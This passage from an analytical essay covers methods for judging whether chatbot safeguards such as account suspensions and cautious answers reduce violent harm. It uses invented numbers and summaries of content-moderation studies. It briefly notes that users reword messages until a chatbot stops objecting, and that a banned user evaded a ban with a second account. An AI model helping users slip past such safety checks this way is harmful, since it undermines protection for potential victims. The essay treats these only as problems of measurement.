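Skilled reviewers make suspension look less effective than it is, but the bias can also go the other way. If reviewers mostly suspend people who make loud, empty threats and overlook quiet planners, the suspended users would have done less harm than the others even without suspension, so suspension looks effective even if it does nothing.

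A company can reduce the problem by having reviewers rate their concern before they decide and including the rating in the history. *Sequential Deconfounding for Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounders* (Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2021) proposes a statistical substitute that infers a hidden trait from the pattern of successive treatment decisions. The method requires the trait to stay the same over time, which may be reasonable for a patient's housing or income, but a user's plans can change suddenly, for example if they set a date for an attack.

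### How much hidden information would change the conclusion?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a certain amount of hidden confounding, works out the range of effects that would be compatible with the data, and repeats this for larger amounts. This doesn't remove the bias. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) develops three versions of the method.

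The propensity version limits how much the hidden information influences the decision. For every account and every possible decision, the analyst assumes that

1/γ ≤ (probability of the decision given the history and the hidden information) ÷ (probability given the history alone) ≤ γ

With γ = 1, the hidden information makes no difference. With γ = 1.25, an account with a recorded 20% chance of staying open could have had a true chance anywhere between 16% and 25%.

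For a yes-or-no outcome that isn't too common, the resulting bounds are simple: the true risk lies between the estimate divided by γ and the estimate multiplied by γ. In the original invented data, the estimated risk is 18% with both safeguards and 24% with neither:

| γ | Risk with both | Risk with neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% |
| 1.1 | 16.4% to 19.8% | 21.8% to 26.4% |
| 1.2 | 15.0% to 21.6% | 20.0% to 28.8% |

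At a γ of 1.1 the ranges still don't overlap, so the safeguards reduce harm even in the worst case. The ranges meet at about 1.15, and beyond that we can no longer rule out that the safeguards have no effect. That takes only a little hidden information, because a γ of 1.15 would let a flagged account's 20% chance of staying open vary only between about 17% and 23%.

However, the bounds are pessimistic because the propensity version sets no limit on how well the hidden information predicts harm. In the example with the date, an account with the trait had a 4.8% chance of staying open (120 of 2,520), compared with 20% for flagged accounts overall. Allowing for that difference requires a γ of 4.2. The risk with both safeguards could then be anywhere from 4% to 59%, even though the trait causes a bias of only 4 points.

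The outcome version assumes that each estimated average risk is wrong by at most δ points. With estimates of 18 and 24, the safeguard still reduces risk for any δ below 3, since both risks could equal 21 only if each estimate were off by 3 points. This assumption is easier to discuss with people who know the reviewers' work, though someone still has to defend the value of δ.

In the subset version, hidden information affects only a fraction ε of accounts. This could suit a company that decides most cases by a fixed rule and sends the hard ones to experts. If experts decided 10% of cases, and their private knowledge could shift the average risk in those cases by up to 20 points, each overall risk would be wrong by at most 2 points. The estimated 6-point reduction would then be off by at most 4 points, so the true reduction would be at least 2 points.

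Bonvini and colleagues judge whether a given γ is large by comparing it with the influence of observed factors. They reanalysed 5,000 births in Pennsylvania to estimate how a mother's smoking affects her baby's weight, using 53 recorded characteristics. The main coefficient for smoking lost statistical significance at a γ of about 1.25. They then removed a random half of the characteristics, measured how much the predicted probabilities of smoking changed, and repeated this 100 times. The typical large change corresponded to a γ of 1.20, so they concluded that the effect would survive substantial confounding. But the margin is thin, and in a second analysis of the same births, the relationship lost significance at 1.25 with one model and at 1.1875, just below 1.20, with another.

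A company could run the same check by hiding half of its recorded warning signs and seeing how much its predictions of the reviewers' decisions changed. But this benchmark assumes that the unrecorded information affects those decisions no more than the hidden signs do. That assumption is doubtful if reviewers read whole conversations and the log contains only a score and a few counts.

For a series of decisions, γ limits the combined ratio, so a discrepancy of 1% a day could compound to a γ of 1.01⁹⁰, or about 2.4, over 90 days. Bonvini and colleagues say that choosing a plausible range for γ, δ or ε is mostly an open problem.

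### Outcomes that the safeguard can't affect

Analysts can also look for signs of hidden confounding with a negative control outcome, an outcome that the safeguard can't affect but the hidden information should predict. For suspended accounts, one candidate is violent crime that the owner committed before the first flag but that came to light only later. The suspension can't have caused those crimes, so if suspended owners committed more of them than owners of open accounts with the same recorded history, the two groups were different from the start.

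Suppose people with the trait in the example are 5 points more likely to have committed an earlier crime. The comparison would then show a gap in earlier crime of 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2 points, where the true effect is zero. The gap shows that the comparison is biased, but to get from it to the 4-point bias in later harm, the analyst would have to know that the trait predicts later harm twice as strongly as earlier crime.

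In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss planned checks of this kind for studies of medicines. They included some outcomes with a well-documented positive or negative association and others with none to gauge the net bias from leftover confounding, poor measurement and differences in follow-up.

A control outcome can miss hidden confounding or suggest it where there is none. If the date of a planned attack has nothing to do with past crime, the check will show no gap and wrongly reassure the analyst. If suspensions sometimes lead to police investigations, the police will discover more old crimes among suspended users, and a gap will appear without any hidden confounding.

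### When every flagged account loses access

Hidden judgment is not a problem when a fully automatic rule makes the decision and the company logs every input to it. If software pauses an account whenever its score passes 0.9, only the score determines the pause. Sequential exchangeability then holds by design for that decision as long as the company stores the score, even if the score comes from a complicated model that read the whole conversation. But the rule pauses every account that scores above 0.9, which violates positivity because no unpaused accounts have scores that high.

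In the invented data, reviewers left 2,000 flagged accounts open, 1,200 with ordinary answers and 800 with cautious ones. If they had suspended every flagged account, those 2,000 would be missing as a comparison group. Which strategies an analyst could still evaluate depends on what happens to the unflagged accounts:

| Strategy, after either kind of answer | All flagged and some unflagged accounts suspended | All flagged and no unflagged accounts suspended |
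|---|---|---|
| Suspend nobody | No | No |
| Suspend everybody | Yes | No |
| Suspend if flagged | Yes | Yes |

Under a rule that suspended every flagged user, the company could still learn that cautious answers reduce harm from 21.6% to 20.4% while the rule is in force, but it could not learn whether the suspensions reduce harm. Without further assumptions, the risk with ordinary answers and no suspensions could be anywhere from 4.8%, if no flagged user would do harm, to 64.8%, if all of them would.

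Software may not warn the analyst. To estimate the risk under "ordinary answers, suspend nobody", a weighting program would use only the 3,200 unflagged open accounts, give each a weight of 2.5 and report their risk of 12%, when the true figure is 24%. Since the risk under "suspend if flagged" is 21.6%, the suspensions would seem to have caused much harm. The analyst could detect the mistake by summing the weights, which add up to 8,000 accounts instead of 20,000.

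Regression fills the gap by extrapolating, which can be just as misleading. Suppose reviewers suspend all the flagged accounts and some of the others. Among unflagged accounts with ordinary answers, the risk is 12% without suspension and 8% with it. Flagged accounts, all suspended, have a risk of 28%. One model assumes that suspension always lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, so the flagged accounts would have had a risk of 32% if left open. Another assumes that suspension always removes a third of the risk, which gives 42%. Both models fit every recorded group with ordinary answers perfectly, but they give overall risks of 24% and 30% if nobody is suspended. The first is correct in this example by construction, but the records would provide no reason to prefer it.

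The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. When a company applies its rule more mechanically, exchangeability becomes more secure, but there are fewer exceptions to compare. Reviewers with discretion make more exceptions, but usually for a reason. If they spared 1% of the 6,000 flagged accounts with ordinary answers, 60 accounts would have to represent all 6,000, and those 60 would probably be the ones whose owners had convinced reviewers that they were writing a novel. Ideally, exceptions would be unrelated to danger, as in a randomised trial.

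### Smaller changes to the rule

Martin and colleagues require positivity only for the treatment sequences that the analyst chooses to give weight to. An analyst can therefore drop strategies that have no data and still estimate the others. The analyst can also ask about changes that stay close to what reviewers already do.

One such change shifts the probability of suspension instead of setting it to 0 or 1. Suppose the company halves the odds of suspension for every account. Flagged accounts have odds of 4 to 1 (80%), which become 2 to 1 (67%), and unflagged accounts go from 20% to 11%. For accounts with ordinary answers, the expected harm rises from 21.8% to 22.2%. If some accounts had been certain to lose access, they would still be certain to lose it after their odds were halved, so this strategy never requires an action that nobody took. The analyst also needs less extreme weights.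 Each open flagged account has to count 5 times to estimate "suspend nobody", but only 1.7 times to estimate the effect of halving the odds.

Bonvini and colleagues report in their conclusion that estimates for strategies of this kind can be less sensitive to unmeasured confounding. In the example with the date, halving the odds changes the decision for 13% of the flagged accounts, so the 4-point bias shrinks to about half a point. But the true effect also shrinks to about half a point, so the bias from the hidden trait would still hide all of it. Estimating the effect of this smaller change gives a more accurate forecast of total harm, but not necessarily better evidence that suspensions work.

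Moving a threshold slightly can also be feasible, depending on the direction. Suppose software suspends every account above 0.9 and reviewers use their discretion between 0.8 and 0.9. The records then contain suspended accounts with scores of 0.85 to 0.9, so the analyst can estimate the effect of lowering the automatic threshold to 0.85. Raising it to 0.95 would require open accounts between 0.9 and 0.95, and there are none. (Comparing accounts just above and below the existing threshold avoids part of this problem, but only for accounts near it.)

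### When one ban affects other accounts

When we write Y(a0, a1), we assume that an account's outcome depends only on its own safeguards. Bans can break this assumption. A banned user may borrow a friend's account or tell others how to avoid detection, and other users may become more careful after hearing about the ban.

Suppose reviewers suspend a random half of 10,000 flagged accounts that would otherwise have a 32% risk of harm, or 3,200 cases. Suspension lowers the risk of the suspended accounts to 28%. If the suspended users also pass on advice that raises the risk of the open accounts to 33%, there are 1,400 + 1,650 = 3,050 cases, so the suspensions prevent 150. An analyst who compares the two halves would see a 5-point difference and estimate that the 5,000 suspensions prevented 250. If the suspensions instead deterred the other users and lowered their risk to 31%, they would prevent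 250 cases, but the analyst would estimate 150. Randomising individual accounts doesn't solve this. The analyst would have to compare whole groups that have little contact with each other, such as countries, and would then have far fewer units.

Reddit, a discussion site, offers some evidence on where people go. In June 2020 it closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content but didn't ban their users, so researchers could follow them elsewhere on the site. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums earlier that year and compared them with other users before and after the closures. The heaviest users of the banned forums stayed on Reddit. Their comments in other forums rose by about 5% in the main analysis (the introduction gives 10%), and they tried new forums in the first weeks. But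 the affected users' comments outside the banned forums contained about 20% fewer slurs than before.

Users of the banned forums replied to each other more often for about a week, perhaps to discuss the closures, and then stopped doing so. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that these users had rebuilt their communities elsewhere on the site or that other users had more contact with them. These results are encouraging for restrictions that close a forum but let its users keep their accounts, and are weaker evidence about banning people. The study counted slurs from a fixed list, which would miss any new coded language, and it didn't measure violence. A chatbot company also can't read what a banned user writes to a competitor's chatbot, so it can't observe the displacement that would matter most.

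### Safeguards that change during the study

Consistency requires "suspended" to mean roughly the same thing for every account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, human review and hash-matching (which recognises known files by a digital fingerprint) among the ways the company finds violations. User reports can also start a case. Any of these can lead to a suspension, for many kinds of violation.

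The rules for closing accounts can also change during the period an analyst studies. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, covered complaints on 8 November about a wave of account closures. According to the report, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card around 2 November, and new usage policies were due on 20 November. OpenAI had not commented on the closures, so their cause was uncertain. The users who complained included people who had shared accounts or resold access. If OpenAI did close accounts for those reasons, an analyst who grouped them with accounts closed for violent threats would add mostly harmless people to the suspended group, making suspension look more effective at preventing violence.

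机器之心 also reports that OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then restored the account with an apology 11 days later. The log may record that ban the same way as a permanent one. Bans can also become stricter over time. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that, after the shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards. If it succeeds, bans will keep people out for longer than they did in June 2025.

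A new classifier can create a false effect even when the safeguard stays the same. Suppose suspension does nothing, and the company replaces its flagging tool halfway through the study:

| | Flagged accounts | Risk of harm | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 1,000 | 30% | 500 |
| New classifier | 1,000 | 20% | 900 |

The new tool flags milder cases, and reviewers suspend more of them because they trust it. Over both periods, 330 of the 1,400 suspended accounts end in harm (23.6%), compared with 170 of the 600 accounts left open (28.3%), so suspension appears to lower the risk by almost 5 percentage points. Comparing only accounts flagged by the same version gives the correct answer of zero, so the log needs to record the classifier version with every score. It should also record the chatbot version, because a new model changes what "ordinary answers" are.

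An analyst can start a separate target trial for each version, but each trial will then include fewer accounts. Pooling the versions gives an average effect that may match none of them. If one kind of suspension lowers the risk by 6 points and its replacement lowers it by 2, the company learns little about the replacement from an estimate of 4 points. Bonvini and colleagues note the same problem in their study of movement and COVID-19 deaths, since a trip to work and a trip to a bar may carry different risks. They leave sensitivity analysis for multiple versions of a treatment to future research.

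### How observational imitations of trials have fared

Observational studies can fail in many ways. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, led by Wang and Schneeweiss, tested how often such studies get the right answer in practice by using American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials of medicines. The researchers registered a protocol for each imitation before analysing its outcomes. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and compared the results with those of the trials, two of which were still under way when they did the analysis.

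The method worked well for LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial found a hazard ratio of 0.87, and the insurance data gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after. The method failed for IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease. That trial found a ratio of 0.85, but the adjusted insurance data gave 1.13, which made the treatment look harmful.

The project used several measures of agreement. After the results were in, the researchers also divided the trials into 16 that they had been able to imitate closely and 16 that they had not:

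| | All 32 | Closer imitations | Less close imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined why results disagreed in 29 of the pairs. Three differences in design accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record it. Other trials required patients to stop their existing medicines when they entered, which doctors seldom do in practice. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients stopped taking it too soon. In these cases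 the two studies partly measured different effects, so adjusting for confounding could not have fixed the problem.

The same mismatches could easily arise with AI safeguards. Some safeguards may act before the log begins, a trial might switch off existing safeguards that every real account keeps, and a 90-day study would miss later harm. Heyard and colleagues' finding is exploratory, since they chose the three differences from ten candidates with only 29 pairs. It also doesn't show that confounding is generally small, because the project had selected trials for which the insurance data contained the key confounders. A company whose reviewers act on unrecorded impressions would not meet that condition.

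The larger review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, which includes the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, found a correlation of only 0.58 between emulation and trial results across 106 pairs, rising to 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. Ninety-nine of the 106 pairs concerned drugs. The review excluded behavioural and policy interventions because they are often complex, dependent on context and hard to standardise or measure. AI safeguards have more in common with those interventions than with drugs, so a company shouldn't expect its own estimates to match a trial as well as these did.

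## What can thresholds, delays and randomised trials add?

Social-media companies have restricted users in stages for longer than AI companies have, and their records have the same flaw because the worst posts get the strongest response. Researchers who study moderation look for cases where something close to chance determined who got the safeguard, or they assign the safeguard at random themselves. They rarely try to record everything that influenced a decision.

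### Comments just above and below a threshold

If software suspends every account that scores above 0.9, an account at 0.901 loses access and one at 0.899 doesn't, although they are about equally dangerous. A regression discontinuity design compares accounts on either side of the threshold and attributes any jump in harm there to the safeguard.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this design to 412 million public Facebook comments that American adults wrote between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

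The score did not settle every case. Facebook also removed some comments below the threshold because users had reported them, and other systems spared some comments above it. The design is then called "fuzzy", and the analyst has to divide one jump by another:

effect = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share that gets the safeguard

Suppose a company suspends 20% of accounts with scores just below 0.9 and 80% of those just above, and the risk of harm is 26% just below and 23.6% just above. Crossing the threshold lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points, but it changes the decision for only 60% of accounts. Suspension therefore lowers the risk for those accounts by 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = 4 points. This is correct only if crossing the threshold affects harm through suspension alone. If a score of 0.9 also triggered a call to the police, the 4 points would include the effect of the call.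 Users must also be unable to steer their scores, but someone might do so by rewording a message until the chatbot stops objecting.

Few comments score almost exactly at a threshold, so the Facebook researchers started with comments within 5 percentage points of it and gave the nearest ones the most weight. A wider band includes more comments, but those on either side of the threshold then differ more in ways other than the safeguard.

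Among users with no recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of comments and posts they wrote in the following week by about a third, and the number that broke the rules by about half. Those whose comments fell just short of deletion wrote about 13 comments and posts that week, of which Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 per user. Over 28 days, the effect on violations persisted, but the effect on how much people wrote was no longer clear. In threads with up to 20 earlier comments, deletion also led other participants to break the rules less often. Hiding a comment had small effects that chance could explain.

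Comments just below the deletion threshold were already eligible for hiding, so the study compares deletion with hiding instead of with doing nothing. It measures outcomes by Facebook's own later enforcement, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed. The result also applies only near the threshold and gives no reliable estimate of the effect of deleting much milder comments or the most violent ones. But a company deciding whether to move a threshold slightly is mainly concerned with the accounts near it.

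Serious harm may be too rare for this design. The one-week estimate for users with no recent violation used 162,000 people, which was enough because Facebook hid or deleted their comments fairly often. Suppose a safeguard halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the threshold changes the decision for only 60% of accounts. The risk would then be 1 in 10,000 on one side and 0.7 in 10,000 on the other. By the earlier formula for two equal groups, a company would need about 1.5 million accounts on each side, all with scores close to the threshold.

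### Users waiting for a moderator

Human reviewers take time to act, and some users stay active in the meantime. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, used this delay to study ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, and about 40% of removals took more than two hours.

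Suppose Ann and Ben each post a comment that breaks the rules. A moderator removes Ann's after three hours and Ben's after four. The analyst compares the last comment Ann wrote before the removal with the first one she wrote after it. Ben's comments before and after the three-hour mark show how much a user's behaviour changes with time alone, because the moderator hasn't yet removed his rule-breaking comment. Subtracting his change from hers gives the effect of the removal.

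The researchers found 775 such pairs who had commented in other discussions and 1,139 who had commented in the same one. In both sets, removal made the user's next comment less likely to break the rules. It had no detectable effect on swearing.

A simpler analysis of 2,752 removals, which compared each user's comments before and after, made removals look much more effective. After a removal, users broke fewer rules, swore less, persuaded more people and commented more often. But people may break the rules when they are angriest, in which case they would probably have calmed down anyway. The same objection applies to an AI company that reports fewer flags after its warnings, since it sends warnings when users are behaving unusually badly.

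The delay design covers only the next comment, and only users who wrote something during the wait and stayed afterwards. These users broke the rules more often than most, and users whose comments were removed were somewhat more likely than others to leave the forum. The design assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the user's behaviour. If moderators dealt with the worst comments first, Ann would tend to be a worse offender than Ben. To limit this problem, Srinivasan and colleagues paired users with similar delays and checked that both groups had broken the rules about equally often before the removal.

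An AI company's review queue could provide the same kind of comparison. If reviewers take flagged accounts in order of arrival, a busy weekend might make some accounts wait six days instead of two, regardless of how dangerous they are. The analyst could take the accounts that had caused no harm by day 2 and compare harm between days 2 and 6 in those suspended on day 2 and those still waiting. This would estimate the effect of four extra days of access, which helps a company decide whether to hire more reviewers. It would not estimate the effect of a suspension over 90 days, because both groups are suspended by day 6. The comparison would fail if reviewers took the most alarming cases first.

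### Before and after the Reddit bans

A policy that starts on a known date allows a comparison over time. Difference-in-differences takes the change in a group the policy affected and subtracts the change in a group it did not affect. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, applied it to the Reddit closures of June 2020 described earlier. They followed nearly 17,000 regular users of the 15 most popular closed forums, along with a similar number of users from three large general forums, for seven months before and seven months after. A program scored the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1. For people who stayed on Reddit, the average scores outside the closed forums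 were:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of closed forums | 0.147 | 0.141 | −0.006 |
| Comparison users | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |

The difference between the two changes is about −0.005. The paper gives −0.006, presumably from unrounded figures, and reports a 4.1% fall. The closures also seem to have driven people away from Reddit. In the next seven months, 15.6% of the affected users wrote nothing there, compared with about 2% of the others.

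These departures make the fall in toxicity harder to interpret, because the estimate leaves out the people who left, and they had been more toxic than those who stayed. If the closures drove away the users they had angered most, the policy would look better than it was. Among those who stayed, 5% had toxicity scores that rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the group's average score. Some of these increases would have happened anyway, but the spread of scores also grew more among affected users than in the comparison group, which suggests that the closures made some people more toxic.

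By contrast, Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the heaviest users stayed and commented more, and that slurs fell by about 20%. The gap between 4% and 20% arises partly because a general toxicity score also counts ordinary rudeness. The disagreement about activity is harder to explain. Average activity can rise while some people leave if the others write enough, but in the data of Cima and colleagues, the affected group became slightly less active overall than the comparison group. The affected users' comments outside the closed forums fell to 68% of their earlier number, while the comparison users' fell to 72%.

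Cima and colleagues included only users who had commented every month from December to March in a forum that Reddit later closed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented in one of 112 such forums between January and March, and compared them with users across the rest of Reddit. Reddit closed the forums during the George Floyd protests, a few months before an American presidential election. Users of political forums might therefore have changed their behaviour more than other users even without the closures, and checking earlier trends cannot rule that out.

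An AI company could use the same design when it introduces a safeguard for one group first. OpenAI applies stricter limits on weapons information to users it predicts are under 18, so it could compare them with users it predicts are 18 or 19, before and after the limits began. The result would be misleading if, for example, school holidays began in the same month.

### Reporting posts at random

A large data set still needs a fair comparison. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, used regression to analyse 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found that users complied more after a bot acted than after a human moderator did. But if bots mostly handle simple violations, such as a missing title, the users they moderated might have complied just as readily with a human.

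Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, ran a much smaller, randomised study. He collected 6,000 Twitter posts, each from a different user. Nearly all contained slurs about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. He reported a random half to Twitter for breaking its rules. Reporting raised the share of posts that Twitter removed within three weeks from about 2.1% to 3.5%. Users whose posts were reported did not significantly change how much they used Twitter or how often they posted hate. The people these users had been replying to spent about 10% more time on the site.

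Jiménez-Durán's experiment is much better evidence about the effect of reporting a post than about the effect of removing one, because reporting led Twitter to remove only about 42 extra posts out of 3,000. It is therefore weak evidence for his conclusion that moderation does not seem to moderate users. Even if removal had stopped all 42 users from ever posting hate again, the average for the reported group would have fallen by only about 1.4%. The study estimated a fall of 1.8%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Twitter also told him that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported accounts, but he could not observe any penalty. Some of those users may have been locked out temporarily, but most of the reported group would still have faced no sanction.

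### Warnings and nudges

Warnings about child sexual abuse material are closer to the steps that OpenAI announced in November. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Tasmania, evaluated a warning that Pornhub showed to British users who searched for such material. Pornhub introduced the warning in February 2021 and added a simple chatbot in March 2022 that directed people to a confidential helpline. By August 2023, Pornhub had shown the warning about 4.4 million times. The chatbot produced 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or online chats.

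Searches for abuse material fell significantly during the study, and the evaluation describes this as a clear deterrent effect. But it had no data from before the warning began and no comparison group without the warning. Searches might have fallen because people learned which words triggered the warning, or because they went to other sites. Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks in summer 2023, which could have been a useful test, but it had changed the wording of the warning twice in the previous two months. Most of the data recorded browser sessions, so the same person could be counted several times. NWG Network, a British organisation concerned with child exploitation, reports that a single warning was enough in 82% of sessions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell in how many of those sessions the user would have searched only once anyway.

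Two randomised trials had such a group. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 528 people trying to enter a decoy website to see a warning or no warning. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to go further, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning and 38% of those who saw the text with an animation. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) ran a similar trial with 474 people seeking "barely legal" pornography. About 75% of those who saw no warning went on, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. The trials provide good evidence that a warning can stop an attempt, but they measured one click, not what people did on other sites afterwards.

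In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension with 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude. A separate language model checked each chatbot response and flagged problems such as invented facts, flattery or overconfidence. The extension recorded the flags without showing them in the first week, then showed them to users in the second. The hidden flags are useful because they identify when a nudge would have appeared in the first week.

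Users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones. Elangovan and colleagues call this increase descriptive because it was not statistically significant across participants (p = 0.32). Yet 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. If each flagged response counted as an independent case, the study would have needed about 3,100 in each group to detect a real change from 8.7% to 10.8%, and it had about 1,000.

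The study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have affected the result. The researchers paid users up to $40 for rating the visible nudges, which probably made users more attentive. The nudges warned people about the chatbot's mistakes, so the study offers little evidence about users who intend violence.

### Why these studies estimate one step

All of these studies estimate the effect of one decision, with everything else continuing as usual. Facebook also has a second step for users who have recently had a comment deleted, suspending their posting rights for 24 hours when another is deleted. For these users, deletion and suspension together reduced later violations by 0.28 per person over 28 days, compared with 0.19 for deletion alone among users with no recent violation.

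Adding the two figures would not give the effect of the series, because the people who reached the second step are those whom the first had not deterred. If Facebook dropped the first step, more people, and a different mix of people, would break the rules again. An estimate from one threshold applies to users who reach it under the current policy.

An analyst could in principle study users who came close to the threshold at both steps. But if 5% of users came close at each step, and coming close at one was unrelated to coming close at the other, only 25 in 10,000 would come close at both. Delays have the same limitation, because a company would need unplanned variation in the timing of both decisions for the same users.

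### Randomising at every decision

Medical researchers evaluate a series of treatments with a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial. They randomise patients at the start and again at later decisions, often with different options for those who have responded and those who have not. Hernán and Robins's imaginary HIV trial is a simple version.

For the 20,000 invented accounts, the first draw could choose between ordinary and cautious answers. Accounts with a flagged escalation during the first week would then enter a second draw between suspension and a 24-hour pause, while the others stayed open. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of harm by 1 point, compared with 4 for suspension. The 10,000 accounts with cautious answers would produce these results:

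| After the first week | Accounts | Probability of these safeguards | Weight | Weighted accounts | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, left open | 6,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 12,000 | 1,680 |
| Flag, suspended | 2,000 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Flag, paused | 2,000 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 8,000 | 2,640 |

The weights are the same inverse probabilities as before, but the company chose the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them from the reviewers' behaviour. To evaluate "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", the analyst adds the rows for open and suspended accounts. This gives 4,080 harms among 20,000 weighted accounts, or 20.4%, matching the g-formula. Without weights, the risk would appear to be 18%, because half of the flagged accounts went to the other option, leaving too few in the calculation.

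The same calculation gives the results for all four strategies:

| Strategy | Harm by day 90 | Accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, pause if flagged | 23.4% | 0% |
| Ordinary answers, suspend if flagged | 21.6% | 60% |
| Cautious answers, pause if flagged | 21.6% | 0% |
| Cautious answers, suspend if flagged | 20.4% | 40% |

Cautious answers followed by a pause prevent as much harm as ordinary answers followed by suspension, and nobody loses their account. A trial that varied only the second step would show that suspension works better than a pause, so the company might never discover that the gentler series could match its current results.

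Randomising both decisions guarantees sequential exchangeability, whatever the reviewers noticed in the conversations, and assigns some accounts to every option. It doesn't help the company find out what people do after losing access, and banned users can still influence others. A trial also needs at least as many accounts as any other study of rare harm, because each strategy uses only some of them.

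### Randomising only the undecided cases

A company can let its reviewers decide the clear cases and randomise only the accounts they are undecided about. Reviewers would mark each account "suspend", "leave open" or "undecided" before the draw, so that they could not change the label after seeing the result.

The odds don't have to be equal. Suppose reviewers are undecided about 2,000 accounts, half with high risk scores and half with low ones. To limit the danger, the company suspends high-scoring accounts with a probability of 90% and low-scoring ones with a probability of 50%:

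| Score | Decision | Accounts | Harms | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Suspended | 900 | 324 | 1/0.9 | 360 |
| High | Left open | 100 | 40 | 1/0.1 | 400 |
| Low | Suspended | 500 | 80 | 1/0.5 | 160 |
| Low | Left open | 500 | 100 | 1/0.5 | 200 |

A simple comparison gives a risk of 28.9% for suspended accounts (404 of 1,400) and 23.3% for open ones (140 of 600), so suspension looks harmful. Weighting makes each group represent all 2,000 accounts, and the risks become 520/2,000 = 26% with suspension and 600/2,000 = 30% without it, which is the correct reduction of 4 percentage points. The company has to log the probability that applied to each account at the time of the draw, because it may later change the odds. Unequal odds also make the estimate less precise, since each of the 100 high-scoring open accounts counts ten times.

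The result applies only to cases where reviewers disagree or are unsure. It can't show whether suspending the obvious cases works, or how much the whole series of safeguards achieves. But it would directly answer critics who want reviewers to be stricter or more lenient, because these are the cases that reviewers would then decide differently.

### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues object to randomised experiments on moderation because leaving some users unmoderated can expose others to harm, and because malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Srinivasan and colleagues also declined to randomise removals, partly for ethical reasons. The ethical objection is stronger for violence than for rude comments. Patients in a drug trial can consent to the risk, but the victim of an attack by a chatbot user would not have consented to the experiment.

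One reply is that nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. Cautious answers could even increase harm, as in the earlier example where users learned to hide their plans. If that is a realistic possibility, giving everyone the safeguard is also an experiment on the public, but without a comparison group. This is a good argument for testing new or disputed safeguards, but not for ignoring a credible threat.

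**Comparing two active safeguards** avoids leaving anyone without protection. Suojellaan Lapsia's *Preventive Pathways* describes an experiment on warnings at Ahmia, a dark web search engine that blocked more than 3 million searches for abuse material over 140 days in 2025. Researchers can test the wording of a warning on such a site while it continues to block every search for abuse material. A chatbot company could compare a pause with a suspension in the same way. However, this kind of trial can't show how much harm either safeguard prevents, because two useless safeguards would produce the same result as two equally good ones. The decoy websites could include a group without a warning because there was no illegal material behind them.

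A company can also randomise timing. If its reviewers can't reach every flagged account on the first day, it could review cases that look equally urgent in random order without leaving more accounts waiting. It could also introduce a new safeguard in a random half of countries in January and in the rest in April. Both designs measure the effect only until the second group receives the same intervention, so neither can detect a benefit that takes a year to appear.

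Jiménez-Durán's experiment suggests adding protection at random instead of removing it. He reported posts that he had no duty to report, so the comparison group was no worse off than without the study. A company could give a random selection of dismissed cases a second review. This would show whether more review prevents harm, though not whether the existing reviews do.

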